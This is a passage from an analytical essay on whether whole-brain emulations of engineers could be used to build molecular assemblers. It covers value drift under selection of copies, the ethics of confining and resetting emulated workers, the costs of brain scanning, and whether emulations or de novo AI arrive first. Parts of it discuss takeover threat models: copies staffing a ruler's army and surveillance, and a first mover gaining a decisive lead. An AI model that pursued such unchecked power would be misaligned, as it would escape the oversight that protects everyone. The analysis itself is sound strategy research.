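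The laboratory's twenty engineers are not in a competitive market, and a careful owner could decide not to select among their copies. Shulman would reply that rivals may be less careful. If an alteration raises output but also the risk of insanity or changed values, competition could force everyone to adopt it, and a country that banned it might fall behind one that did not. He thinks perhaps only some form of global governance could stop this. Hanson's long response, *Shulman On Superorgs*, describes Shulman's paper as an auxiliary argument for the Singularity Institute's view that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. A reader can doubt that prediction and still accept that selection changes what a group of copies cares about.

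### Shared mistakes and new power

A team copied from one person shares that person's weaknesses, which makes a majority vote less protective and drift harder to notice. Suppose each engineer has a 10 percent chance of believing a bad argument for releasing a replicator, and a majority must agree before the team acts. If twenty engineers judge independently, the chance that eleven or more are fooled is less than one in a million. If the team is twenty identical copies of one chemist, either all are fooled or none are, and the chance is 10 percent. Real teams fall somewhere in between, because colleagues influence one another and copies diverge with experience. Copies that start from the same state and work on the same project may also drift in the same direction, leaving none with an unchanged colleague to compare herself with.

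A working assembler would also give the engineers power that nobody could easily check. Many people in history behaved well until nobody could stop them, and some gave up power they could have kept. But they all lived among people who thought at roughly their own speed, so their behavior is weak evidence about how someone would act if she experienced five years, or a thousand, for each year lived by the people her decisions affect.

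Copied minds could also give a ruler power without the assembler. Shulman points out that copies from a single saved state could staff an army, a civil service and a police force, with a copy assigned to watch each of the other residents if the ruler wanted it. The copies could uphold a liberal constitution or run a permanent tyranny. The people who run the computers are also at risk of drift, because daily power over the emulations might change even a decent technician. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza compare the manager of a simulated world to a god, who can adjust the inhabitants' minds, bring disasters on them or go back to an earlier save point.

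### Consent and the treatment of emulated workers

If an emulated engineer can suffer, the methods that keep her values stable may wrong her. Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) gives an overview of these problems and proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he explained that nobody can prove software feels pain, so it is safer to assume that emulated animals may feel as much as real ones and to give them virtual painkillers. He takes a firmer view of human emulations, holding that if one suffers, that is as bad as a human suffering.

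The scan is fatal, and Sandberg compares it to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. The first emulations may be brain-damaged. He thinks their makers would have a duty to look after them and might not be allowed to switch them off. He leaves open whether the makers could store a damaged emulation and try again.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a harsher beginning, in which a company builds an emulation called Emma from the combined brain scans of thousands of volunteers and adjusts her by trial and error. After several million years' worth of brain activity, her mind resembles a dream or a psychosis, and it takes about another million to become coherent. The company then tests her for safety in a sealed virtual laboratory. Bradley and Saad argue that confinement, surveillance and the modification of goals, which are standard ways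 to make AI systems safe, could easily wrong a being like Emma. They want developers to delay such systems until they have solved the ethical problems, though they do not claim that safe and decent treatment is impossible.

Unlike Emma, the chemist remembers agreeing to the plan, as any copy of a volunteer would. This partly addresses an objection in *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022). Adults often make themselves vulnerable, for example by falling in love or boarding a plane, but they choose to do so. An emulation cannot agree to its own creation, because it does not exist yet.

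How much that memory counts depends on whether she is the person who agreed, and philosophers disagree about similar cases. Shulman cites a survey about a teletransporter that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third of the philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer that the traveller dies. Even if she is the person who agreed, agreeing to take a job does not mean agreeing never to leave it.

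Chomanski thinks the main problem is the power that others have over an emulation. He starts from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition, in which one person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish and can get it only from the other, who is free to withhold it. The emulated chemist fits this definition because she depends on one laboratory for everything that keeps her running. Anyone with access to the system could also erase, alter or secretly copy her.

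Chomanski imagines a genie who offers a man called Balthasar the chance to give a frozen embryo a decent life, on condition that Balthasar alone controls a device in its brain that can change its personality or kill it. Accepting seems fine if everyone always acts justly, but terrible if people enjoy cruelty. He concludes that whether it is right to create emulations depends on what stops people from abusing them. He expects competing institutions to protect emulations better than one central authority would.

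Mistreatment can also change the chemist's values. She might resent one manager at first and, after ten years of forced work, care less about biological people in general. Resetting her makes her forget the grievance without fixing its cause. She can also see from the date that three years are missing and guess why. If the laboratory deletes the copies that complain, it is selecting for obedience again.

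### Age against numbers

A laboratory could limit drift by limiting how long any one copy lives. The work then needs more copies:

copies needed = person-years of work / subjective years each copy may live.

If each copy is limited to 5 subjective years, a project of 10,000 person-years needs 10,000 / 5 = 2,000 copies, or a hundred of each engineer. At a speedup of 5, each copy lives through its five years in one calendar year. Running all 2,000 at once, at 20,000 H100-equivalents each, would take 40 million H100-equivalents, which is the 2026 memo's estimate of the world's total stock at the end of that year. Renting them for the year at $2 an hour each would cost about $700 billion, if that many could be rented at all.

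Most of this demand comes from the deadline. If the laboratory ran 200 copies at a time and replaced them every year, it would finish in ten years with 4 million H100-equivalents. Keeping the same 200 copies for 50 subjective years each would take the same time and hardware. A one-year deadline is of little use if the experiments take twelve years. The invented project is also far smaller than 10,000 person-years. Twenty engineers thinking for 18 years do 360 person-years of work, so a 5-year limit would require 72 copies, or about four in succession for each place on the team.

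The main drawback of a short life is that each new copy has no memories from after the scan and has to learn the project from documents. If that takes *r* subjective years out of a life of *L*, then *P* person-years of work require *P* / (*L* − *r*) copies. The table applies this formula to 10,000 person-years of work at a speedup of 5, where a subjective year costs $70 million.

| Subjective years each copy may live | Copies, with no relearning | Copies, with half a year of relearning | Cost with relearning |
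|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,000 | $1.4 trillion |
| 2 | 5,000 | 6,667 | $930 billion |
| 5 | 2,000 | 2,222 | $780 billion |
| 20 | 500 | 513 | $720 billion |
| 50 | 200 | 202 | $710 billion |

A 5-year limit costs about 10 percent more than a 50-year limit, while a 1-year limit doubles the cost. But half a year of training may be too little for a field like mechanosynthesis. Hanson says in Extropy that fast uploads might quickly learn a job from books, but that people learn most jobs mainly by watching and working with colleagues. An engineer who has seen hundreds of failed attempts to place a carbon pair knows things about the images that she never thought to write down. Old copies could teach new ones for a few months, but they might pass on their changed attitudes along with their skills.

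Shulman suggests avoiding most of the relearning by letting one copy learn the material, saving her, and making later copies from that saved state. Each engineer would then learn the project once instead of a hundred times. But the saved chemist has half a year more experience than the one who was scanned. If the laboratory saves a new state every time the project moves on, then after forty updates even its youngest engineer has twenty extra years of experience and any drift that occurred during them.

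### Remedies and what they cost

Instead of deleting each engineer after five years, the laboratory could pause and store her, with a promise that someone will run her again when computing is cheaper. Each engineer takes up about 1.6 petabytes. At $20 a terabyte, storing all 2,000 copies costs about $64 million, roughly a ten-thousandth of what it cost to run them for the year, so the laboratory can't use the price of hardware to justify destroying them. It is harder to get the engineers to believe the promise, since they can't complain while paused if someone breaks it.

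Returning an engineer to a saved state removes drift more thoroughly than retirement, and Shulman suggests that members of a superorganism could agree to it in advance for that reason. It also erases everything she has learned but not written down. Sandberg told Live Science that emulations could have "partial deaths", losing only the time since their last backup, and that these do not seem as bad as ordinary death. Hanson compares such a loss to forgetting a party because one was too drunk. That comparison is reasonable for a single night, but an engineer reset after five years may lose a marriage, several friendships and work she was proud of, and the people who remember her will have lost someone too. More frequent resets are kinder in this respect, but she spends more of her time relearning.

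Mixed teams would give the engineers colleagues who do not share all their mistakes. The laboratory could combine copies of different people, older copies with fresh ones, and emulations with biological staff. It would have to pay for more scans and find more suitable volunteers, who are already scarce. Meetings with biological colleagues would also cancel much of the emulations' speed advantage, because they would have to slow down or wait for answers. A mixed team would argue more, which is partly the reason to have one, but an owner racing competitors might start replacing the members who object.

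The scan kills the originals, so the laboratory can consult them only by starting the copies it saved at the beginning. It could show the first-day chemist what her older copy plans to do and ask whether she approves. Forty subjective hours of briefing and discussion would take eight hours at a speedup of 5 and cost about $320,000, a small sum compared with the rest of the project. She might reject a sound plan because she hasn't had five years to understand it, or accept a bad one because the older copy knows how to persuade her. Biological colleagues should therefore join the briefing, though they will also find the work hard to follow. Starting the first-day chemist also creates another person, whom the laboratory must afterwards pause, delete or keep running.

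Chomanski prefers competing institutions, which suggests letting an unhappy engineer move to another host. She would be less vulnerable if several independent companies could run her, and a laboratory that might lose its engineers would have a reason to treat them well. But an engineer who leaves takes the assembler design with her, and every new host is another place from which someone could steal her and the design. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) similarly favour making emulation technology open, but only tentatively, and warn that openness may be the more dangerous choice if computers cannot be made secure. The owner of a half-finished assembler would probably cite the risk of theft as a reason not to let its engineers move.

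## Whether brain scanning needs nanotechnology

The laboratory must scan its twenty engineers before it can run them as emulations. The scan must show details a few dozen nanometres across throughout a whole brain, and some writers expect molecular machines to do this work. If nothing else can do it, the plan is circular, because the laboratory would need assemblers to make the emulations that are meant to invent assemblers.

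How serious this problem is depends on what "nanotechnology" means. Some people mean Drexler's assemblers, while others mean any device with working parts between 1 and 100 nanometres across, which includes many products biologists already buy. If a scan needs assemblers, or robots that only assemblers could build, the plan fails. If it needs very small probes inside the living brain, the plan fails only if those probes can't be made without assemblers. If it needs only better microscopes, the plan isn't circular, but the scan would be extremely expensive.

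### Robots, probes or microscopes

Drexler expected neurobiologists to use virus-sized robots to study the brain cell by cell, and molecule by molecule where necessary. Robert Freitas, one of the designers of the carbon-placing tools, has written about medical robots small enough to travel through the blood vessels and monitor neurons in a living person. Only a molecular factory could build machines like these, and the laboratory doesn't have one.

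Ralph Merkle's 1989 report supports the view that microscopes are enough, because it relied on electron microscopes, although he also worked with Freitas and wrote about repairing frozen brains with molecular machines.

Eth argues that emulation is unlikely without "nanoscale neural probes", which would send data from inside a living brain and which nobody has built yet. In an online discussion of his paper, he described them as nanoparticles or nanorobots that could monitor every neuron in a large circuit at once, tracking many chemical signals in each. They might contain ordinary chip circuitry or consist of folded DNA, neither of which requires an assembler.

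Sandberg and Bostrom thought microscopes would be enough to scan a brain. Their roadmap proposes running many automated electron microscopes in parallel on a preserved brain. Experiments on living neurons, for example in dishes, would supply the information missing from the images, and researchers would alternate between modeling and experiments until the models were good enough. Readers can check how much microscopes have improved since then in the technical survey by Zanichelli and colleagues.

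### Slicing a brain for electron microscopes

Microscope resolution has not been the obstacle to brain scanning for a long time. A synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres wide, and the gap between its two neurons is 20 to 30 nanometres. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres across and can run for many centimetres. To follow them, researchers want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres on a side. An ordinary light microscope blurs anything much smaller than 250 nanometres, but electron microscopes achieved a resolution finer than 2 nanometres in 1944.

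At death, technicians pump a fixative through the blood vessels to lock the brain's structure in place, then remove the brain and cut it into pieces about a millimetre thick. They stain the pieces with osmium or another heavy metal that sticks to membranes. A diamond knife shaves each piece into sections around 30 nanometres thick, and an electron microscope scans every section. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from one section to the next.

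A one-millimetre cube yields about 33,000 sections. A human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains 1.2 million such cubes, which makes 40 billion sections. Any section can tear, fold or lose tissue, and the software has to follow an axon correctly through 33,000 sections to trace it across a single cube.

The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller ones and can record 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts. After allowing for downtime and changing samples, Zanichelli and colleagues put the sustained rate at 100 to 200 million. With voxels 10 nanometres on a side, a human brain has 1.2 × 10^21 of them, so at the higher rate one microscope would need

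1.2 × 10^21 / (2 × 10^8) = 6 × 10^12 seconds,

or about 190,000 years. At the lower rate it would need 380,000. The survey also cites an estimate of 30,000 microscopes working for a decade, which is 300,000 microscope-years and falls between the two.

At the same sustained rate, scanning a 500-cubic-millimetre mouse brain would take about 80 microscope-years, or four years with twenty machines. This is a projection, since nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain this way.

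Each microscope costs $0.5 million to $10 million, and maintaining it for three to five years costs about as much again. If the machines last five years, scanning one human brain uses up 38,000 of them, which costs $38 billion to $760 billion including maintenance. Only a handful of facilities worldwide own several of the fastest models.

Electron microscopy also leaves out most of the chemistry. The images show membranes and the shapes of synapses, but not which receptor proteins a synapse contains. Two synapses that look alike may respond quite differently to the same signal, and a modeller who has only the images must guess how each one behaves.

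### Swelling a brain for light microscopes

Expansion microscopy, introduced in 2015, enlarges the tissue instead of improving the microscope's resolution. Technicians chemically preserve the brain and cut it into slices, typically 50 to 70 micrometres thick. They soak each slice in chemicals that form a gel throughout it, and anchor the tissue's molecules to the gel. They then loosen the tissue chemically so that it can stretch, and add water. The gel swells evenly in every direction, pulling the molecules apart while keeping their arrangement. Technicians can repeat the process with a second gel. After a sixteenfold expansion, a 50-nanometre axon is 800 nanometres wide, which is large enough to see with a light microscope.

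LICONN, a method published in 2025, brought this close to what electron microscopes achieve. It distinguishes details of about 20 nanometres across the image and 50 in depth. The team stained all the protein in samples of mouse cortex and hippocampus, traced the neurons with software borrowed from electron microscopy, and corrected the tracing by hand. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the result was about as accurate as the best electron-microscope work.

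LICONN also shows some of the chemistry. Antibodies carrying fluorescent dyes attach to chosen proteins, so the team could tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones and find the junctions through which some cells pass current directly. Other expansion methods have labelled about 20 proteins in the same tissue. But only about five colours fit into one round of imaging, so a laboratory would have to stain and image the brain four times to label all 20. The LICONN team partly avoided this by training a neural network to predict the locations of certain proteins from the structural image alone.

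The published version of LICONN took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, or about 1.35 cubic millimetres a year. At that rate, one microscope would need roughly 900,000 years to image a human brain, over four times as long as a fast electron microscope. However, the microscope used was a standard laboratory instrument that was not built for speed. Light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a thin plane of tissue and photograph all of it at once, already record voxels about 56 times faster. If they could image LICONN samples, a human brain would take 16,000 microscope-years. At $175,000 to $250,000 each, enough microscopes to finish in one year would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion.

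The last estimate combines a sample preparation and a microscope that nobody has yet shown working together at the necessary resolution. A sixteenfold expansion multiplies the volume by 4,096, which dilutes the dye heavily and leaves little light for a fast camera. It also turns a 1.2-litre brain into almost five cubic metres of wet gel, in pieces that must not warp differently from their neighbours. Zanichelli and colleagues note that nobody has tried expansion on anything close to this scale. Four rounds of staining would raise the total to 64,000 microscope-years, which is still far less than electron microscopes would need.

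X-ray imaging is much faster but too coarse for now. A consortium called SYNAPSE, which uses about ten synchrotrons (ring-shaped particle accelerators that produce very bright X-rays), can image a cubic millimetre a minute. It wants to map a whole human brain, which would take a little over two years at that rate. Its target resolution of 300 nanometres is enough to locate cells and long fibres but not to resolve individual synapses. Other groups have imaged single synapses with X-rays, but far more slowly.

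| Method | Finest detail | Chemistry it can show | Machine-years for one human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | a few nanometres across, about 30 in depth | very little | 190,000 to 380,000 |
| LICONN as published | about 20 nanometres across, 50 in depth | several chosen proteins | about 900,000 |
| LICONN samples with faster optics (not yet shown) | the same, if the optics allow it | the same | about 16,000 per round |
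| X-rays at SYNAPSE's speed | 300 nanometres | very little | about 2 |

### From images to a wiring map

Until recently, checking the software's tracing was expected to cost far more than taking the pictures. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons reports a 2023 estimate for a complete mouse connectome by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, with twenty electron microscopes running for about five years, and human proofreading would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. The whole project could take 17 years. The proofreading would cost between $100 and $300 for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons.

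Even that figure may have been too low for the hardest cells. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a proofreader needs about 40 hours to check the local branches of one large neuron in mouse cortex, which costs $400 at $10 an hour. In a sample of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people.

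Software has since cut this work. Google's PATHFINDER, released in 2025, was trained on thousands of checked neurons and rejects joins that would produce an implausible one. Its developers report that it lets people proofread 84 times faster, at 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. At $10 an hour, proofreading a mouse brain would cost about $74 million. A human brain would cost nearly $180 billion, so the software would still have to improve a good deal. The reported speed comes from a preprint and was achieved on unusually clean images.

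E11 Bio, a nonprofit, wants to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its method uses viruses to carry genes into the brain, where each neuron makes its own random combination of marker proteins. After expansion and staining, the combination works as a barcode, so software can recognise a neuron on the far side of a torn section without tracing it across the tear. Using 25 markers that are each present or absent gives about 34 million combinations. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that about 10 million neurons in a human brain would still share a code with a neuron they connect to, though their positions would help to separate them. Delivering the genes is harder, because the viruses have to reach nearly every neuron while the person is alive, and one of the better ones reaches 5 to 20 percent of cells when injected into the blood.

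These advances led Schons to estimate that a mouse connectome is now possible in about five years for $100 million, though he had thought the idea absurd when he read Wellcome's figures. He multiplies his mouse costs by a thousand to estimate about $100 billion for the first human brain and tens of billions for each later one. The human brain is closer to 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's, which would make the first scan more expensive. If the first scan cost $100 billion and each later one cost $20 billion, the laboratory would pay $480 billion for its twenty engineers.

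The largest data companies could store the compressed images of one brain. Uncompressed, at two bytes per voxel, the images take up over 2 zettabytes, a noticeable fraction of the world's digital storage. Existing compression reduces this 128-fold, to around 20 exabytes, without spoiling the tracing.

### What researchers have mapped

The largest success has been with the fruit fly. By September 2025 researchers had complete, proofread maps of a female fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, and of a male's entire central nervous system, and were working on a second female. They had also imaged the whole brains of several larval zebrafish and were checking the tracing. Schons expected one of the zebrafish maps to be ready in 2026.

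The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. Results published in 2025 describe about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but people have fully proofread only about 1,700 of the neurons. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres. The US National Institutes of Health wants to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the field, lists the first complete mouse connectome among projects that would cost $100 million or more.

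For humans, the record is also about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the brain. Surgeons removed the tissue from an epilepsy patient's temporal cortex. The scan, published in 2024, produced 1.4 petabytes of images, in which software identified about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses. The first release included 104 proofread cells.

Going from a millionth of the brain to the whole is a huge step, and some problems appear only at full size, such as slicing an organ 14 centimetres wide into even sheets. But researchers scanned the first millionth without molecular robots, and the remaining tissue contains no smaller structures. A preserved brain also doesn't move, heal or decay, so a laboratory can spend years scanning it or add more microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that mapping a mammal's brain is hard but faces no fundamental barrier of the kind that seems to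 limit recording from a living one.

### Recording a living brain

A scan of dead tissue shows which neurons connect but does not show them firing. Nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal at once. Researchers have covered about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, in both cases too slowly to catch every signal. In mice they can watch about a million neurons, roughly 1 percent of the brain. In people, a thin silicon probe inserted during surgery picks up about a hundred neurons, usually for 10 to 20 minutes.

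The limits are mostly physical. In the best optical methods, researchers give an animal a gene for a protein that makes its neurons glow when they fire, but brain tissue scatters the light. Even the deepest microscopes can image only 1 to 1.3 millimetres down, and a human brain is about 93 millimetres tall. Electrodes can go deeper, but they damage the tissue they pass through and record only the neurons next to them. MRI covers the whole brain from outside, but each voxel averages over many neurons, and the scanner measures blood oxygen, which takes about ten seconds to rise and fall.

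Sampling every human neuron 200 times a second would require 17 trillion measurements a second. By Schons's figures, the best optical recordings cover a million cells about 20 times a second, which is about 20 million measurements a second, or nearly a million times too few.

Small wireless implants could in principle avoid the problem of depth. One proposal, "neural dust", would scatter sensors through the tissue and use ultrasound to power them and read them out. Researchers have made it work in the nerves and muscles of rodents. The sensors might eventually shrink to 50 micrometres, but one of that size for each neuron would still fill almost 11 litres, nine times the volume of the brain. To fit 86 billion sensors into 1 percent of the brain, each would have to be about 5 micrometres across, smaller than most cells, including its power supply and transmitter. If each used a billionth of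 a watt, together they would add 86 watts of heat to the brain, which normally gives off about 15.

A machine that does all this would be very close to the robots that Drexler and Freitas imagined. So if an emulation required recording every neuron in the chemist's living brain, we would need something close to advanced nanotechnology before we could make the emulations meant to develop it, however good microscopes became.

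### What the recordings would be for

Much depends on whether the laboratory needs recordings from the chemist herself or only from neurons like hers. Her memories and character seem to survive without continuous brain activity. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until their brains fall electrically silent, and those who recover generally wake up as the same people. Whatever makes them who they are must therefore persist in the brain's structure and chemistry, which a good enough scan could capture without recordings of neural activity.

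A brain restarts by itself because physics drives it, but a modeller has to work out what that physics will do. Two neurons with the same shape and connections can behave differently if they have different ion channels. Zanichelli and colleagues say that inferring function from structure is an unsolved problem. They add that passive recordings often fail to identify the right parameters, because many different sets can produce the same activity. Experimenters have to stimulate one neuron and watch how the others respond.

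They can do this in other brains. In mice and fish they switch chosen neurons on and off with light, while surgeons' offcuts of human cortex stay alive long enough for researchers to measure single cells with fine glass pipettes. In the most useful experiments they record an animal's neurons and then scan the same animal's brain. One group recorded about 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva and then put its brain under an electron microscope, a project that has cost over $10 million since 2019. With enough matched data of this kind, a model might learn to predict how a neuron behaves from its shape, connections and proteins. The laboratory could then apply the model to the chemist's scan. Schons considers this promising and surprisingly underexplored, and also speculative. (It would have to cover the update rules for learning too.)

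Work on the fruit fly is somewhat encouraging. In 2024 researchers at Berkeley built a model of the fly's brain from its wiring map and a judgement about which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread through the feeding circuit much as it does in real flies. But most of the model brain stayed silent during the test, and the model could not learn.

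The worm C. elegans has only about 300 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring map since 1986, yet nobody has emulated it faithfully. Critics often mention this, and it does show that a wiring map alone isn't enough. Schons replies that the worm is hard to record because it bends and swings its head too fast for tracking software to follow. Researchers could get the missing data by tracking the worm better and stimulating its neurons one at a time, so the lack of an emulation is weak evidence on whether brain scanning needs nanorobots.

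### Whether biology can supply the probes

Eth has a more detailed reason for doubting that microscopes and lab dishes are enough. Neurons compute inside their branches as well as at their cell bodies. They use about 10 common transmitters and some 200 other signalling chemicals, some of which drift through the fluid between cells without crossing a synapse. Nerve fibres also influence one another through weak electric fields, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, change how signals pass. Most of these discoveries surprised scientists, and he expects more surprises. Biological systems often behave differently in a dish, so he concludes that researchers must observe this small-scale activity in large circuits inside living brains.

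He is probably right that studying neurons in dishes won't be enough. Those neurons don't go through sleep, receive hormones from the rest of the body or take part in an animal's behavior. Conclusions from mice also need checking, because electron microscopy suggests that primate neurons receive two to five times fewer connections than mouse neurons.

The probes might not have to be machines nobody has built, because biologists already put nanometre-sized protein sensors into living brains. These proteins change their glow when they bind a particular chemical, and an animal's own cells make them once a virus has delivered the gene. One dopamine sensor responds in about ten milliseconds. Working sensors exist for glutamate and several other fast transmitters, and for 12 to 15 of the slower signalling chemicals. Hundreds more chemicals still lack sensors, and researchers can follow only a few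 at a time, only where light can reach in the brain.

A commenter in the online discussion made a similar objection, saying that people were already developing this kind of technology and that it was not nanotechnology. Eth replied that it was, because its parts are between 1 and 100 nanometres in size, as are those of much of biotechnology. On that definition, his claim that emulation needs nanoscale probes is easy to accept. But the claim no longer makes the plan circular, because a laboratory can order a virus that carries a sensor gene without having an assembler.

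Another commenter suggested avoiding the scan by attaching an artificial cortex to a living brain. The cortex would take over the brain's functions as the brain aged, until the whole person was in the machine. Eth thought this would be much harder. The designers would have to understand in detail how the brain processes information, or the result might be intelligent without acting like the original person. They would probably also need nanotechnology to make the connection, and nanotechnology is what the emulations are meant to develop.

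The evidence therefore supports the microscope version for the brain's structure, but with a serious reservation, because the largest human sample is a millionth of what the laboratory needs. For the brain's activity, the evidence supports a mild version of Eth's claim, that someone will have to measure living synapses at very small scales, but in animals and tissue samples and with tools that biology can provide. Poor measurements would make the emulations less accurate. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic because their builders will have to pool data from many brains, and a generic engineer would lack the known character that made the chemist worth copying.

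Assembler-built robots would become necessary only if neurons differed from person to person in ways that no stain reveals. Researchers could test this in mice by recording as much as possible of a trained mouse's brain activity, scanning its brain, and building two emulations, one from the scan alone and one from the scan and the recordings. If the two behaved equally like the original mouse, the laboratory could skip recording its engineers' brain activity. If only the second behaved like the original, better microscopes would not be enough, and the laboratory would have to find out what the scan had missed.

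## Whether emulations could arrive before capable AI

Researchers can probably scan a brain without assemblers, but it would take them many years, and capable AI will probably arrive first. "Capable AI" here means a system that can do the engineering planned for the emulations, whether people design it from scratch or model it on the brain. The laboratory's plan works only if its emulated engineers start work before such a system exists.

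### Three orders of arrival

If emulations arrive first, engineers of known character design the assembler and may influence how people build AI afterwards. But the laboratory's research on neurons may help someone build brain-like AI first. The laboratory would then have an engineer that learns somewhat as people do, but may lack their compassion and has no history that anyone can check.

If de novo AI arrives first, emulations would come too late to replace it. Someone who owns an AI system that can design molecular tools has little reason to wait for the emulated chemist, who would cost tens of thousands of dollars an hour to run. She might still be useful as a trusted adviser or inspector working alongside AI.

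### Hanson's case for emulation first

Hanson thought for a long time that emulations would arrive before AI built from scratch. Besides the argument about porting software, he relied on a rough estimate of the pace of AI research. He used to ask AI researchers how far their own specialty had come towards human ability in the past twenty years, and they typically answered 5 to 10 percent. At that pace, the whole way to human ability would take two to four centuries. Emulation needs only better scanners, better models of brain cells and cheaper computers, so Hanson expected it within about a century.

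He defended this view in 2008 in a long exchange of blog posts with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher. People call it the AI-Foom debate, after a slang word for an AI improving itself explosively. Yudkowsky doubted that past progress could be extrapolated so smoothly. He thought intelligence might depend on a few deep insights about how to organise a mind, since human brains are not very different in design from those of chimpanzees. If so, a small team could go suddenly from unimpressive programs to overwhelming ones.

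Shulman granted for the sake of argument that emulations came first, but questioned Hanson's expectation of a competitive economy with many owners of emulations. He thought the first group to succeed might keep its emulations to itself, copy its best researchers, and have the copies improve the emulation software until no rival could catch up. If he is right, the laboratory could gain a decisive lead by arriving first, but so could an owner with much worse intentions.

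De novo AI has advanced much more since 2008 than the additional 5 or 10 percent that Hanson's extrapolation implied. This progress came largely from training big networks on enormous amounts of data, which also fits poorly with Yudkowsky's picture of a small team with a few insights.

### Eth's comparison

Eth compares the safety of the routes, starting from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument for preferring de novo AI. In this argument, de novo AI can eventually become more powerful than any emulation because the design of the human brain does not limit it, so people will have to get through its arrival sooner or later. If emulations come first, people face two dangerous transitions instead of one.

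Eth answers that emulations could make the later transition safer. They might be cleverer than biological people and would have more time to think. They could also give an AI system far more feedback while it learned human values, since they could answer its questions at high speed. He expects a dangerous emulation to improve itself more slowly than a dangerous de novo AI, because the brain is messy and therefore hard to improve. This slower pace would give society time to stop it.

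The disagreement comes down to three probabilities. Let *e* be the chance that the arrival of emulations ends in disaster. Let *a* be the chance that de novo AI ends in disaster if biological people build it, and *b* the chance if emulations build it. Getting emulations first is safer when

(1 − *e*)(1 − *b*) > 1 − *a*.

Suppose *a* is 30 percent and *e* is 5 percent. Then *b* has to be below about 26 percent, so the emulations need to be only slightly better at the job than biological people. If *e* is 20 percent, *b* has to be below 12.5 percent, which is much harder to achieve. These numbers are invented, and Eth gives none.

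Most work on the brain helps brain-like AI as well as emulation, and he considers brain-like AI the least safe of the three. He would therefore speed up work on nanoscale neural probes, which he thinks emulation needs and brain-like AI can probably do without. Probes would still help brain-like AI somewhat, which might let it arrive before de novo AI. He thinks this matters less than helping emulation arrive before brain-like AI, because those two are likely to arrive close together, while de novo AI could arrive much earlier or later than both. If probes changed the gap between two technologies by five years, they could reverse a three-year lead but not a fifteen-year one.

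Eth would also rather speed up protective research than try to slow down dangerous research. He argues that campaigns for a slowdown might provoke a backlash, and that only careful developers would listen, leaving the dangerous research to less careful ones.

His reasoning about close races is still sound, but it leads to a different conclusion in 2026 than it did in 2017. De novo AI is now so far ahead that five years' worth of improvement in probes would probably not change which kind of system comes first.

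### The spillover objection

People who worry about AI were once fairly keen on emulation. In an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, the vast majority of participants thought emulation would be a safer route to human-level AI (Salamon 2011, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*).

Participants in a two-day workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit were more cautious. *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, an online discussion of the workshop's report, quotes its main findings. The group put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14 percent if de novo AI came first. Their best guess was still that humanity should not accelerate emulation, because they thought this would bring superintelligent machines of some kind sooner and that having less time to prepare made a good outcome less likely. The 14 percent figure reflects one small group's opinions, and the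 report acknowledged many shortcomings in how it had collected them.

The report also expected brain-like AI to arrive before emulation. A commenter in the same discussion didn't see why, since knowing how to simulate a neuron might be no more useful for building a mind than knowing how to make a transistor. Another replied that evolution has already made neurons suitable for intelligence, and that the brain is a working example of how to connect them. Researchers could also copy its simpler subsystems long before they could copy the whole brain.

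That reply contains the main objection to emulation research. To emulate a whole brain, a project must first learn to emulate parts of it, such as a single neuron that learns correctly or a small patch of cortex. AI developers could use those parts immediately. The laboratory can't use them until it has nearly all of them, because a partial emulation of a chemist can't do a chemist's work. A project that stops four fifths of the way has therefore helped to build brain-like AI without producing any emulations.

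Secrecy might help in principle, but the project would need thousands of people and many suppliers, and some of those people would change jobs and take what they knew with them. The laboratory also could not avoid the problem by copying brains without understanding them, because a machine that can copy a whole cortex can also copy a small piece of one.

The objection looks different if the brain is divided into learning machinery and innate drives, as in the section on values. A scientist who understands how one patch of cortex learns understands much of the learning machinery, but must work out the circuits behind the drives one by one. Researchers could therefore have a powerful learning system many years before they knew how to make it care about people.

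On this view, brain maps are the safer part of the research. A map of the cortex mostly records what one animal has learned and shows little about how it learned it, while a map of the hypothalamus would help explain compassion. Research on update rules is the dangerous part, but the laboratory's engineers can't do without those rules.

The 14 percent can show how much spillover the plan could tolerate. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 25 percent if emulation comes first and 8 percent if brain-like AI does (both figures invented). A research programme takes some probability away from de novo AI and divides it between the other two. If a share *x* goes to emulation, the programme helps when

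25*x* + 8(1 − *x*) > 14,

which means *x* has to be above about 35 percent. A programme that usually ended in brain-like AI could still be worthwhile, but one that did so nine times in ten would not. This leaves out the workshop's concern about timing, which would raise the threshold.

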